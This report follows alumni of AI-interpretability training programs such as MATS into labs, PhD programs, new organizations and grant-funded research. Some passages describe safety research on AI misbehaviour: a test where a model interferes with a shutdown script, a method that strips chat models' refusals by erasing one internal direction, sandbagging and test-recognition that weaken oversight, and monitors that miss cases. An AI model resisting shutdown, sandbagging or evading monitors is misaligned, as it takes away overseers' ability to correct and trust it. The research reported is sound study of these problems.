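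A member of Anthropic's interpretability team thought MATS had put too much emphasis on iterators. In spring 2024, the team's most important open position was for a manager, because a shortage of managers was likely to limit its growth. The same person said one of the team's largest papers would have been impossible without research engineers solving very hard engineering problems. MATS replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators, so labs still need many more iterators in total. Both views can be right because a manager can be the most urgent hire on a team that will later need several researchers, but a training program would be wrong to conclude that it should produce mostly managers.

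In the interviews from late 2025, labs still wanted iterators, but many organizations expected that to change. Most technical organizations thought connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over routine experiments. Some teams at frontier labs said their way of working had already changed completely in three years. Experienced engineers were getting more out of AI tools than beginners, because they could spot bad code and tell the model what to fix. Beginners were more likely to accept code that someone later had to rewrite.

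If those employers are right, a fellowship that mainly teaches people to run experiments quickly is preparing them for jobs that will become scarcer. Nanda's emphasis on research taste looks like better preparation. But these are predictions by people who were hiring in 2025, and MATS acknowledged, when a reader asked, that it hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up. Employers who say they will need more connectors may also not create those jobs.

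MATS also found that labs separate research on safety methods from the work of putting those methods into products. For example, a researcher might show that a probe detects harmful requests, and an engineer then has to add it to a deployed model without making the model slower or less helpful. Labs tend to fill the product jobs from their existing engineering staff, so a former fellow usually has a better chance at a research job. Conmy's work on Gemini shows that an alumnus can do both kinds of work after joining a lab.

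### What they work on now

At Google DeepMind, alumni joined a team that would soon change its view of what interpretability could achieve. Nanda had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but in July 2025 he told Robert Wiblin, who hosts an AI podcast, that he no longer saw a realistic path to understanding them that deeply and reliably. He thought interpretability could still be useful alongside other safeguards.

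One reason is that a partial explanation gives limited reassurance. If researchers understand 90% of what happens inside a model, the deception could be in the other 10%. Another reason is that simpler methods kept doing well. The field had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to break a model's internal activity into separate features that a person can recognize. In 2025 the Google DeepMind team, including Conmy, reported that these had done poorly on practical tasks and that it would give them lower priority. Ordinary probes, which take far fewer resources to build, often worked better.

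Nanda gave Wiblin an example of what the team does instead. In one widely discussed kind of test, a model working through easy maths problems interferes with a script that is about to shut it down, which looks like a desire to survive. Nanda's colleague started by reading the model's chain of thought and found that the model was trying to finish the problems, or had guessed that the script was the real puzzle. The researchers then changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, and the interference stopped completely. They had planned to use more elaborate tools but no longer needed them.

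This was good research, but it didn't require a lab. Nanda pointed out that anyone could do the same with an open model. Access matters more for work such as Gemini's probes, which have to run on a product with very many users.

Former fellows helped set the new direction. The team argued for it in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. According to Conmy's publication list, he, Engels and Chughtai are among the paper's first five authors, along with Nanda. Conmy, Engels and Chughtai also co-wrote a 2026 paper on making probes reliable enough for Gemini.

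The change has also taken people away from interpretability in the strict sense. Engels now studies how post-training causes a model to behave well or badly, and stress-tests models for alignment problems. Conmy was working on post-training by June 2026. Both still worked at Google DeepMind at that point, but Nanda might not have counted them as interpretability researchers. Nanda told Wiblin that interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment work, which makes it hard to treat such moves as losses.

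Gurnee's job at Anthropic is closer to what REMIX taught. He develops methods for extracting circuits from frontier models, where a circuit is a group of connected parts that produce a behaviour. He also studies models more broadly, without accounting for every part.

Google DeepMind's researchers also still study the insides of networks. In 2026, a post listed among Nanda's introduced WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions that measure how well a tool can put a model's unspoken intermediate steps into words. The need for such tools is growing, because researchers can learn less from a model's chain of thought when the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Another of his recent posts reports that a model called Astra can do about seven arithmetic steps in a row during a single pass through the network, without writing anything down, while the next best models manage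 about four.

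## Who went into PhD programs and university research?

Of the 18 people who answered MATS's follow-up on its spring 2024 extension, four were pursuing a PhD and one had joined a frontier lab. MATS didn't break the four down by subject, so they may not all have studied interpretability. Another 18 people didn't answer, so the share of the whole group pursuing a PhD could be anywhere from 11% to 61%.

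When MATS reported whose plans had worked out, it also grouped people starting a PhD with people continuing one. The program may have moved a fellow into academia if she won a PhD place with a paper she wrote there, whereas a student who returned to her university after three months at MATS was already in academia, though she may have learned a lot. A count of academics also leaves out anyone who quit a PhD to join a lab, even if they learned most of what they know at university. Some participants in programs such as MATS are well past the PhD stage. Nanda (2025) mentions a handful of professors among them in *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*.

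MATS's current figures cover 631 participants since late 2021, but MATS doesn't give the share at universities or say whether its 75% includes PhD students who study interpretability. It names four academic groups that alumni have joined: the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, the Alignment Research Group at New York University, David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University, and Mila in Montreal. Only Bau's laboratory specializes in interpretability. The same list includes 24 companies, nonprofits and government bodies but no headcounts, so it doesn't show that universities take fewer people.

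Nanda counted only his former fellows at labs, a minority of the people he has mentored, so his count doesn't show how many went into PhD programs or university research. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, added that several others had government or regulatory roles. Some of the rest are presumably at universities.

### Returning, starting and leaving

Wes Gurnee, who finished his PhD at MIT before joining Anthropic, stayed involved with MATS after his fellowship there. In the winter of 2023-24 he helped Nanda supervise a project on why chat models refuse harmful requests, according to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the post that previewed the results.

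Arditi, Obeso, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one "direction" that largely controlled refusal. A direction is a fixed pattern, which can be stronger or weaker, in the long list of numbers that makes up a model's internal activity at any point. When they erased this direction, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones too. The first author, Andy Arditi, was a MATS fellow. The project let Gurnee supervise other people's research, which PhD students don't always get to do.

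Josh Engels was studying interpretability for a PhD in Max Tegmark's group but left early. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) connects his PhD with his MATS fellowship, because Tegmark and Nanda are both coauthors. MATS lists Engels as the fellow on the paper. It tested whether sparse autoencoders make better probes in four situations where probes tend to struggle: few examples, one class much rarer than the other, some wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data. Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over simpler methods.

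Nanda then persuaded Engels to leave MIT a few years before he would have finished and join the team at Google DeepMind. Anyone counting alumni in February 2025, when the paper appeared, would probably have listed him at a university, but he was at the lab by that autumn.

Johannes Treutlein started a computer science PhD at CHAI after MATS, though not in interpretability. At MATS in summer 2022, he worked under Evan Hubinger, who was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* with him. MATS doesn't claim that the fellowship got him into the PhD program. American universities usually make PhD offers in the spring for the following autumn, so if he started in autumn 2022, he would have had his place before the summer program began. If he started a year later, his work with Hubinger could have helped. Treutlein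 does credit MATS with matching him with Hubinger, which he thinks would have been harder otherwise.

Treutlein started a PhD after MATS and has worked at Anthropic since 2024, on stress-testing alignment. He had been in the PhD program for at most about two and a half years when he joined, which is too short to finish a typical American PhD, so he probably left or took leave.

Marius Hobbhahn, who has a PhD in machine learning, now runs Apollo Research rather than working at a university or AI lab. He wrote about mechanistic interpretability during his MATS fellowship in the winter of 2022-23.

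### What a fellowship adds to a PhD application

PhD applicants have to convince a professor that they can do research, and many have only grades and a student project to show. In his guide for newcomers, Nanda calls public research output the best credential for a job, a PhD or informal work with a mentor. He thinks it matters little whether someone wrote a good paper at a famous university or alone. His fellows often have a conference paper within months of taking up the subject, which would be fast for a first-year PhD student.

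The timing of a program can also help PhD applicants. Arditi's cohort finished its main phase in March 2024, and the refusal paper was online by June 18. Most American PhD programs set their deadlines in December, so a fellow on that project could have applied with a finished paper and six months of reactions to it. Someone who attends in summer could post a draft by December but would rarely know by then whether a conference had accepted it.

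Applicants also need references. A mentor can explain in a letter which of a paper's authors had the ideas. The letter will count most with professors who know the mentor's work. Interpretability is a small enough field that professors often do, as the collaboration between Tegmark and Nanda suggests. A mentor at a company may help less with applications to a department with nobody in the field.

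A fellowship also lets people find out in twelve weeks whether they like research, before they commit to several years of it. A fellow who dislikes the work can stop without having moved to another city for a PhD.

None of this shows how many alumni got PhD places because of the programs. MATS mentors choose people who already look promising, some of whom would have got into a good university anyway. To measure the effect of MATS, someone would have to compare the share of fellows who later received PhD offers with the share among applicants it narrowly rejected.

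### What a PhD offers, and what it lacks

PhD students get far more time for research than MATS fellows. The MATS fellowship lasts 12 weeks, and the program accepts over 80% of fellows for an extension of six to twelve months. Even with the longest extension, fellows get about 15 months, while a PhD usually takes four to six years. MATS pays fellows $1,250 a week, or $15,000 over the 12 weeks, and also covers meals and housing. The stipend is equivalent to $65,000 a year, which is more than most American PhD students receive. But PhD students can plan several years ahead without applying for another grant every few months.

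She also has more freedom to choose her subject. Fellows who work on a mentor's subject are more likely to finish something in three months, but they get less practice at finding a research direction. In the interview for 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that the field still needs people who can set new research agendas, and that a PhD is often a better place to learn this than a company. People he respects who had done PhDs had told him the same, and they thought that being left alone for a while was one of the best ways to learn.

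The freedom to choose your own problems is a strong argument for a PhD if the employers MATS interviewed are right that people who come up with new directions will become more valuable. Some of them also doubted that three months was long enough to show whether someone could work independently. A student who has chosen her own problems for four years has much better evidence that she can. But this freedom comes with little support, and Nanda knows many people who were miserable during their PhDs, as well as some who loved them.

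Most PhD students also teach or help supervise undergraduates, and they finish with the degree that universities normally require of professors. So if everyone who trains in interpretability leaves for a company, universities will have fewer people able to supervise the next PhD students.

Universities mostly can't offer access to the internals of frontier models. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of their best systems, which interpretability researchers need, so university researchers work on open models instead. The refusal paper shows how much they can do with those, but they can't assume that every finding also holds for a larger, private model.

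Computing is another constraint for PhD students. MATS gives each fellow $2,000 of computing a week, or $24,000 over the main program, while a PhD student's computing budget depends on her supervisor's grants. Since 2024, Bau has led the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared facility that lets researchers run experiments remotely on the internals of large open models. Students can use it to study models too big for their laboratory's own machines.

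A PhD may not teach the engineering that labs want. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that academics and independent researchers can often manage with quick, small-scale code in an interactive notebook, and that people mostly learn to handle a large company's codebase by working at that kind of company. This helps explain why a fellow with good papers may suit a PhD program better than a lab, but she could spend five years at a university and still lack those engineering skills.

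Research fashions can change during a PhD. Someone who began in autumn 2022 would typically finish around 2027, and the most popular interpretability methods have already changed more than once since 2022. A PhD student can change topic without asking a manager, but a thesis built around one method may look dated by the time she finishes it.

Nanda also worries that the pressure to publish discourages academics from admitting the limits of their work. A paper by Kantamneni and colleagues is a counterexample, since ICML accepted it even though its main result was negative. But it is only one case, and its authors were well known.

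### Finish the PhD, or take the job?

Nanda doesn't have a PhD. He joked to 80,000 Hours that the most important reason for his success was not wasting five years on one. His serious advice is to treat a PhD as a place to learn, and to leave when you find somewhere better. If a student gets a research job at a serious organization and expects it to go better than the PhD, he thinks the PhD has already served its purpose. Students can often take a year's leave before deciding whether to quit, which makes a wrong decision easier to undo.

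He thinks Engels was right to leave, but he hired Engels and admits to being very biased. His own career is also weaker evidence for skipping a PhD than it looks. He told Wiblin that he was lucky to enter interpretability when it was tiny, because a newcomer to a fast-growing field can very quickly become one of its most experienced people. Several hundred people have trained in the subject since then, so somebody who skips a PhD now can't expect the same.

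Gurnee and Engels were both MIT students who trained with Nanda, and both now work at frontier labs. Engels got there sooner relative to his studies, while Gurnee had longer to develop his own research. It's impossible to know whether Gurnee would have got the same job without the degree. Two very successful people can't settle the question for the average student, but they show that labs will hire people either way.

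Nanda describes a paper as a portable credential in hiring, one that counts the same wherever the researcher wrote it. He says a PhD from a prestigious group mainly makes employers more likely to read the paper carefully. By his account, someone who already has several good papers on language models gains little from the degree itself when applying to labs, but may gain a lot from the years of practice.

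Only fellows with a lab offer can choose between a lab and a PhD, and most don't have one. For those doing independent research or looking for work, the alternative to a PhD may be a series of short grants, which makes several years of pay and supervision look much better. They can still leave the PhD if a lab hires them later.

Nanda thinks a researcher's supervisor will matter more than whether they are at a university or a company. Good researchers aren't always good managers, and he warns that famous professors are often the worst supervisors because they have so little time. He has heard of some who try to delay their students' graduation to get more work out of them. He advises applicants to ask a professor's current students privately how much of the professor's time they get, and to stay away if the answers are bad, however good the professor's reputation.

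Taking a job first doesn't rule out a PhD either. Bau completed a master's degree in 1994 and didn't start his doctorate until 2015.

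## Which new organizations and government teams did alumni start or join?

Some alumni started their own organizations. The best documented are Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception; Timaeus, which studies how networks change during training; and Decode Research, which builds interpretability software. All three have founders who went through MATS. MATS publishes profiles of its alumni, so its founders are easier to find than any from REMIX or ARENA.

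### Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn wrote about interpretability at MATS in the winter of 2022-23, with Evan Hubinger as his mentor. Within about a year he had founded Apollo Research, which was publicly announced in 2023. He had more experience than a typical beginner, having also done a PhD and worked independently on alignment before he ran Apollo.

Apollo started under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives donations and handles legal matters for a project that isn't a legal entity. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo said it made the change because demand for its tests was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). Investors led by the venture firm 50Y paid for a separate product team. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an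 outside valuer, but hadn't decided what the nonprofit would do next.

To protect its purpose from commercial pressure, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of everything else. The first mission director is the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Apollo will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. Apollo didn't mention a veto, so the other two directors can presumably outvote Kokotajlo. The company said it was still working on further safeguards.

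Apollo now does little that resembles what Hobbhahn wrote about at MATS. Apollo Research says it currently studies scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), advises governments, and builds tools for monitoring AI agents, and it doesn't list interpretability. Labs include its test results in the reports they publish with new models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*. Its product, Watcher, lets a company see what its AI coding agents are doing and enforce rules on them. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the company said it expected to hire more people for research, policy and national security later in the year. Hobbhahn has since testified on scheming before the US Senate.

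### Timaeus and Decode Research

Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, was in the same cohort as Hobbhahn and had the same mentor, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. During the program he became interested in how AI systems develop as they train. He then helped organize two conferences on the subject, which led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability. Timaeus studies when and how structures form inside a network during training, while most interpretability researchers study finished networks. It uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning that uses the geometry of a model's possible settings.

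Joseph Bloom co-founded Decode Research after a fellowship under Neel Nanda in the winter of 2023-24. Decode Research's funding request listed its team as Bloom, Curt Tigges and Johnny Lin. MATS attributes the organization to someone from its summer 2024 cohort, which doesn't match Bloom's profile. MATS may mean another co-founder, or it may have put Bloom in the wrong cohort because his own cohort's extension phase ran into that summer.

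Decode runs Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. It began as a game in which players explained what individual neurons responded to, and a language model scored their explanations. Neuronpedia reports that it collected more than 10,000 explanations, about half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game helped with only one part of one research question. In early 2024, Lin dropped the game at Bloom's direction and refocused the site on sparse autoencoders.

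Sparse autoencoders are meant to split a model's internal activity into recognizable features, such as "this word starts with E". A single model can have millions of features, and someone has to work out what each one means. Neuronpedia gives each feature a dashboard for researchers to examine. In its funding request, Decode planned to make 40 million dashboards for Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders from Google DeepMind, and to have a language model write an explanation for each feature. It had already made about 20% of the dashboards and planned to spend the whole grant on computing.

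Decode has remained a charitable project. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Ashgro Inc. as its fiscal sponsor. Decode also hosts SAE Lens, Bloom's free software for training sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia was still adding tools in autumn 2026, although Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made sparse autoencoders a lower priority the year before. The site now also offers other ways of reading a model's internal activity, including the attribution graphs that two Anthropic fellows helped make available, so Decode doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders alone.

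### Less certain cases

In autumn 2025, *Apply to MATS 9.0* credited MATS alumni with co-founding Apollo, Timaeus, Atla AI, Leap Labs, Theorem Labs and Workshop Labs. The next advertisement, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, added Simplex and left out Atla AI. Both lists end with "and more", so the omission doesn't show that Atla AI closed. Neither list gives founders or founding dates, so it is hard to tell who had studied interpretability in the program.

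Jessica Rumbelow listed Leap Labs as her employer when she co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues. Simplex works on computational mechanics, which uses ideas from physics about how systems store information to study neural networks. MATS lists computational mechanics among the research agendas its fellows helped develop. Ryan Kidd describes Theorem as a venture-backed security start-up in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025).

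There isn't enough evidence to count Poseidon Research as an organization founded by alumni. MATS lists it as the affiliation of Robert Krzyzanowski, an alumnus who works on mechanistic interpretability, but doesn't call him a founder. In the same profile, he describes himself as an independent researcher. He may have written that before he joined Poseidon, or Poseidon may be a loose arrangement in which he still works independently.

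Some founders worked on subjects other than interpretability at MATS. Thomas Larsen studied under John Wentworth and then Nate Soares, and wrote an overview of the main approaches to AI safety. He continued his research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who had no academic background, worked as a contractor testing GPT-4 before its release and then co-founded PRISM Eval, which built an automated system for provoking bad behaviour from models. The claim that 10% of MATS alumni co-founded start-ups covers people like them, so it is weak evidence of how often interpretability fellows become founders.

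### How a fellowship turns into an organization

Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that it is hard to find people who share your research aims and whom you enjoy working with. At MATS he could get to know other fellows and follow their research without committing to anything.

That is an advantage over meeting a co-founder at a conference. Two people who share an office for ten weeks learn whether the other finishes things, admits mistakes and is tolerable to work with when an experiment fails. If they work badly together, they leave at the end of the program as planned. If they had started an organization first, they would have to sort out money, staff and legal duties before parting.

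They also need an idea that other people will support. Hoogland could develop one through his conferences before Timaeus depended on it. Bloom had software that researchers could try. A funder can judge a group like that by something it has made more easily than it can judge a proposal from strangers.

The first grant often depends on contacts too. Kidd writes that he would probably have struggled to make the connections he needed to expand MATS without a workshop he attended in the winter of 2021-22. He thinks founders are at a disadvantage if they can't get into the shared offices that grantmakers visit. Another alumnus, Kay Kozaronek, credits MATS with teaching him some fundraising and giving him an entrepreneurial spirit. He now works on AI Safety Connect, which brings diplomats together with people in AI safety. A fiscal sponsor also helps new organizations, because the founders can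 accept donations before they have their own charity.

All of this makes Hobbhahn's claim plausible, but he made it in a testimonial that MATS uses for recruiting, and he has since become a MATS mentor. He might also have founded something without help. A safer conclusion is that MATS affected when Apollo started and who was in it. There is less evidence of MATS's influence on Decode, since neither Bloom nor MATS claims that the founders met at MATS.

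Most of the early alumni who founded organizations came through a program designed for research. MATS now has a track for founding and field-building, in which founders and chief executives mentor people who are starting organizations. Future counts of alumni start-ups will therefore include those founded by people who joined MATS for that purpose, and comparing these counts with the 2023 cohort's would overstate how well the program turns researchers into founders.

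### The UK AI Security Institute

In August 2025, Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that two of his alumni led research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). He didn't name them, but one is almost certainly Joseph Bloom, AISI's Head of Model Transparency.

MATS's *Joseph Bloom* describes Bloom's path from a double degree in computational biology and statistics in Melbourne to interpretability research. He worked independently on decision transformers, which predict actions much as language models predict words, and maintained TransformerLens, a library that many beginners use. He then joined MATS, followed by Decode Research and AISI.

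He also became a mentor at LASR, another research program, where he worked with fellows on a flaw in sparse autoencoders. A feature for words that start with E should activate on "Europe", but sometimes it doesn't, because a separate feature for "Europe" also represents its first letter. Bloom points out that anyone tracing how the model spells then has to include many of these special cases instead of one feature. The flaw also matters for safety, since a monitor that relies on one feature could miss cases without warning.

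Bloom's team at AISI works on the broader problem of keeping oversight of AI models reliable. Governments and labs judge a model partly by testing it and reading its reasoning, but a model may recognize a test and behave better than usual, or write out reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. According to AISI's job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the team studies how such problems weaken oversight and develops ways to detect them. Some of these methods examine the model's internals, and others only its outputs. The team has also published research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In May 2026 AISI published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and the team tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

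Bloom thinks the work is worth doing in government because politicians will need people who know which rules would work if they decide to regulate AI firmly. Even if they don't, AISI can find flaws in a lab's safety measures and press it to improve them. He also argues that AISI has better incentives than a lab, because its staff can't have significant conflicts of interest and many senior people there could work at a frontier lab but have chosen not to.

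He was recruiting when he wrote this, and he admits that some junior staff may hope to move to a lab later. AISI also has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs, because it depends on them for early access to models. But its incentives still differ from theirs in an important way, because it doesn't earn anything when a model ships.

Jay Bailey, another MATS alumnus, evaluated frontier models at AISI but has since left. MATS now lists him at Arcadia Impact.

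### Who was still there?

In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* listed six of its 29 authors at Apollo: Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai, Lucius Bushnaq, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Stefan Heimersheim and Alejandro Ortega. It listed only Bloom at Decode.

Of these seven, Bloom was a MATS fellow and Chughtai appears to have been one. Sharkey seems to have been a mentor, because MATS lists a paper he wrote with two coauthors and identifies only the coauthors as fellows. It is less clear whether Bushnaq, Goldowsky-Dill, Heimersheim or Ortega took part in a training program.

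Chughtai and Bloom have both left. Chughtai is now at Google DeepMind and Bloom is at AISI, so a count of alumni at small organizations based on the list would now be wrong about both. Two people are too few to estimate how often alumni leave, and affiliations on papers can be out of date when the paper appears.

Rumbelow and Hoogland are on the same list, at Leap Labs and Timaeus, and MATS still lists Hoogland as Timaeus's executive director. Of the five founders described above whose later careers MATS or the founders themselves have reported, only Hobbhahn and Hoogland still run the organizations they started, though people who run an organization have more reason to stay than its employees do. Bloom has gone into government, Larsen is a researcher at the AI Futures Project, and Feuillade-Montixi is building a second company, WeaveMind.

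Neuronpedia has continued without Bloom, with Lin as its main contributor. Apollo has grown, but it has changed its legal form and most of its subject matter. Counting where alumni work, which organizations survive and how many people still do interpretability can therefore give three quite different answers.

### Does the field need more founders?

Kidd, who helps run MATS, thinks researchers have too much status in AI safety and founders have too little. He acknowledges an obvious conflict of interest and calls his post "a lot of hot takes" with less support than he'd like.

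Kidd's main argument is that founders can help the field grow faster, because a founder can create jobs for many people while an extra employee adds only one. He wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, which would take growth of about 33% to 78% a year. He estimates that the number of working researchers grows by about 25% a year, which would make it only six times larger in that time. Kidd believes there are enough promising ideas to occupy the new researchers, and names interpretability as one of the areas that could absorb more people.

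This fits the complaints of fellows in the spring 2024 extension, who thought there were too few safety jobs. A fellow who founds an organization that nobody else would have started creates new jobs, whereas one who joins an existing organization takes a job that the next applicant might have done almost as well. But this doesn't show that the field lacks founders. The employers MATS interviewed in 2025 were short of senior researchers to supervise newcomers, and new organizations need senior researchers too.

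Kidd also blames funders who held young organizations back for fear that they would grow too fast. Redwood's experience suggests that the fear had some basis, since its chief executive called scaling up too quickly the organization's most important error.

In the first reply to Kidd's post, a commenter asked whether the central examples of AI safety founders were the people behind Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, followed by those behind Mechanize, a start-up that makes training data for AI systems. All of them had some connection to people worried about AI, and the commenter thinks they have made the danger worse. The commenter argued that encouraging founders could produce more such companies, because a young person who tries to start something in "AI safety" will, by default, end up selling vaguely safety-related training tasks to big labs.

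Kidd answered that he meant other founders, including those of Redwood, Apollo and Goodfire, an interpretability company. He knew of only two training-data start-ups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote it. The commenter replied that selling such data had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more of these start-ups would appear within a year or two.

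A single frontier lab can affect AI more than 150 small nonprofits, for good or ill, so counting organizations doesn't answer the objection about OpenAI and Anthropic. The count does make the objection less relevant to most fellows, who have no prospect of raising the billions a frontier lab needs. None of the alumni organizations described here trains frontier models.

The commenter's other argument applies better to them. An ordinary start-up soon learns from its customers whether its product is useful, but customers can't tell an AI safety organization whether it has made a catastrophe less likely, so its founders have to rely on their own judgment. The commenter wants them to show that judgment first, by publishing their thinking or working for a long time under someone who does. Kidd thinks founders can test their ideas without publishing original research, but he accepts that people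 who start research organizations should often lead papers themselves.

The disagreement about research organizations is therefore smaller than the tone of the exchange suggests. Hobbhahn, Hoogland and Bloom had all done research before or while they built their organizations. They are good examples of what a founder can add, but they don't show what happens when a program encourages people without research experience to found organizations.

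Apollo will be an early test of the argument about customers. It now has investors and a product, Watcher, which companies will pay for if it keeps their coding agents under control. Apollo says it chooses problems whose solutions should carry over to much more capable systems, but sales can only show that Watcher is useful today.

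## Who pays alumni to work independently, and how long do they stay independent?

Alumni without an employer can apply to a charitable fund for a stipend while they do research. About a third of respondents to MATS's follow-up on its spring 2024 extension were working this way. Funders usually pay for a few months at a time. Public records are detailed enough to follow four interpretability alumni after their grants, and all four later took jobs.

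### The extension phase

For many MATS fellows, independent research begins in the extension phase. In spring 2024, almost all the fellows who stayed on wanted to continue projects that had only started to progress in the main program. Fellows needed a mentor's endorsement and a good research plan to get one of the 36 places. A selected group of MATS alumni and contractors assessed the plans. Fellows also had to find their own funding, which generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that specialized in small grants, or Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

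The MATS extension was already close to independent research. An outside funder paid the stipend, while MATS provided a research manager and office access. Almost half the fellows worked remotely, mainly for visa or personal reasons. London suited many of the others because foreigners could get a visa for up to six months of independent research there, compared with typically three months at a time in the United States.

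MATS now offers funded extensions of up to a year, so fellows can put off applying to outside funders for much longer than the 2024 group could.

### Applying for a grant

Applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund described their plans and how much money they needed. A fund manager investigated each proposal, and others could give their opinions. The managers could vote when they disagreed, and they leaned towards funding a proposal if one manager was very excited about it and the rest were neutral.

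The fund accepted 159 of 825 applications (19%) between May 2023 and March 2024, according to its payout report. It paid out 141 grants averaging about $38,000, which covered biosecurity, policy and YouTube videos as well as AI research.

Funding for interpretability researchers varied widely. Keith Wynroe received $22,395 for five months of further study and open projects after MATS, or about $4,500 a month. Thomas Kwa received $75,000 for six months of research on interpretability and control, or $12,500 a month. Experience, location and computing costs may explain some of the difference. Part of Kwa's plan was to use knowledge of a tiny language model's internals to prove how accurate the model is. He later co-wrote a paper with proofs of this kind for a small network trained to pick the largest of several numbers.

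Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", who each decide alone which projects to support. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Some of Manifund's early money went to organizations, including $143,000 for Timaeus, which has since merged with Resolution.

Mentors sometimes fund research themselves. Through Manifund, Neel Nanda gave $55,000 for four to six months of independent research on improving sparse autoencoders. He also gave $16,047 for computing so that four MATS fellows could scale up a new method before a conference deadline. A $70,000 grant recommended by Open Philanthropy once supported Nanda's own independent interpretability research.

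### From a grant to a job

The four alumni received these grants:

| Researcher | Funder and date | Amount | Period | Purpose | Later positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Bailey | Long-Term Future Fund, June 2023 | $50,000, including expenses | Six months | Joseph Bloom's project on decision transformers | AISI, then Arcadia Impact |
| Joseph Bloom | Manifund, July 2023 | $25,000 | Six months | Independent interpretability research | Decode Research, then AISI |
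| Bilal Chughtai | Long-Term Future Fund, August 2023 | $48,084 | Six months | How attention heads represent several things at once, supervised by Nanda | See next row |
| Bilal Chughtai | Long-Term Future Fund, October 2023 | $42,460 | Not published | Interpretability research, mentored by David Bau | Apollo Research, then Google DeepMind |
| Hoagy Cunningham | Long-Term Future Fund, October 2023 | $35,923 | Not published | A paper on sparse autoencoders, and later research | Anthropic |

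Cunningham found a job fastest. His grant was partly to help him draft a paper by the end of his time at MATS. By May 2024, seven months after the award, he was at Anthropic and had co-authored *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which applied sparse autoencoders to one of the company's deployed models. Another co-author, Monte MacDiarmid, had shared a $40,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to turn research on steering language models into academic papers, though it is unclear whether he had attended a training program.

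Chughtai's two grants totaled about $90,500. He was at Apollo Research by January 2025, when Sharkey and colleagues published their review. He therefore worked independently for at most 17 months after the first award, and possibly much less.

Bloom had already worked as an independent researcher for six months when Manifund paid for six more. He then joined MATS, which gave him a way to stop working alone. He also attended the first round of ARENA, according to his online profile.

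Manifund credits its $25,000 grant with helping Bloom release SAE Lens and work with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope. That may give the grant too much credit, because when Bloom switched to sparse autoencoders, he was also working under Nanda at MATS, and another funder, Lightspeed Grants, had given him enough money for six more months.

These and other cases suggest that independent research is usually a stage between training and a job. Arthur Conmy worked independently for less than a year in 2023, and put "independent" in quotation marks on his CV. Several people in the spring 2024 extension group told MATS that they were between positions, or doing independent research while they looked for something permanent.

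Some people stay independent longer. The Long-Term Future Fund had paid Logan Smith, who also worked on sparse autoencoders, $40,000 every six months for two years. It gave Sviatoslav Chalnev $35,000 in July 2023 for independent interpretability research and $40,000 in April 2024 to continue it. However, neither Smith nor Chalnev is clearly an alumnus of a training program.

According to his CV, Adam Karvonen joined MATS under Nanda in April 2024, then won a one-year independent research grant from a funder he doesn't name. He then returned to MATS under Owain Evans. He also did some consulting during this period, so the grant may not have been his only income.

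The evidence that independent work is a stage before a job is limited to four people and five grants. All five grants date from June to October 2023, when far fewer people had trained in interpretability. The Long-Term Future Fund also gave Chris Mathwin $28,325 for six months of independent work after MATS and Danielle Ensign $60,000 for six months during the MATS extension, but its payout report lists no outcome for either. Any grantees who gave up research when the money ran out would be much harder to find than someone who joined Anthropic.

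### What independence costs

Researchers on six-month grants soon have to apply for funding again. Most of the extension fellows who were considering independent research worried about its stability, and some felt they were taking large personal and professional risks to get into AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund also considered how hard independent research can be on people when it helped Gabriel Mukobi with tuition for a master's degree at Stanford. Its managers compared him with MATS graduates who might otherwise have received the money. They thought a master's student would face less personal hardship than an independent researcher, because universities offer more social support and protection for mental health.

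Isolation also slows the research. Some extension fellows missed the energy of the main program, and past fellows advised newcomers to find collaborators early. In one case, new fellows were extending an earlier fellow's project without knowing that person. MATS thinks an early introduction could have saved them several weeks. In a laboratory, a colleague would probably have mentioned the earlier work to them.

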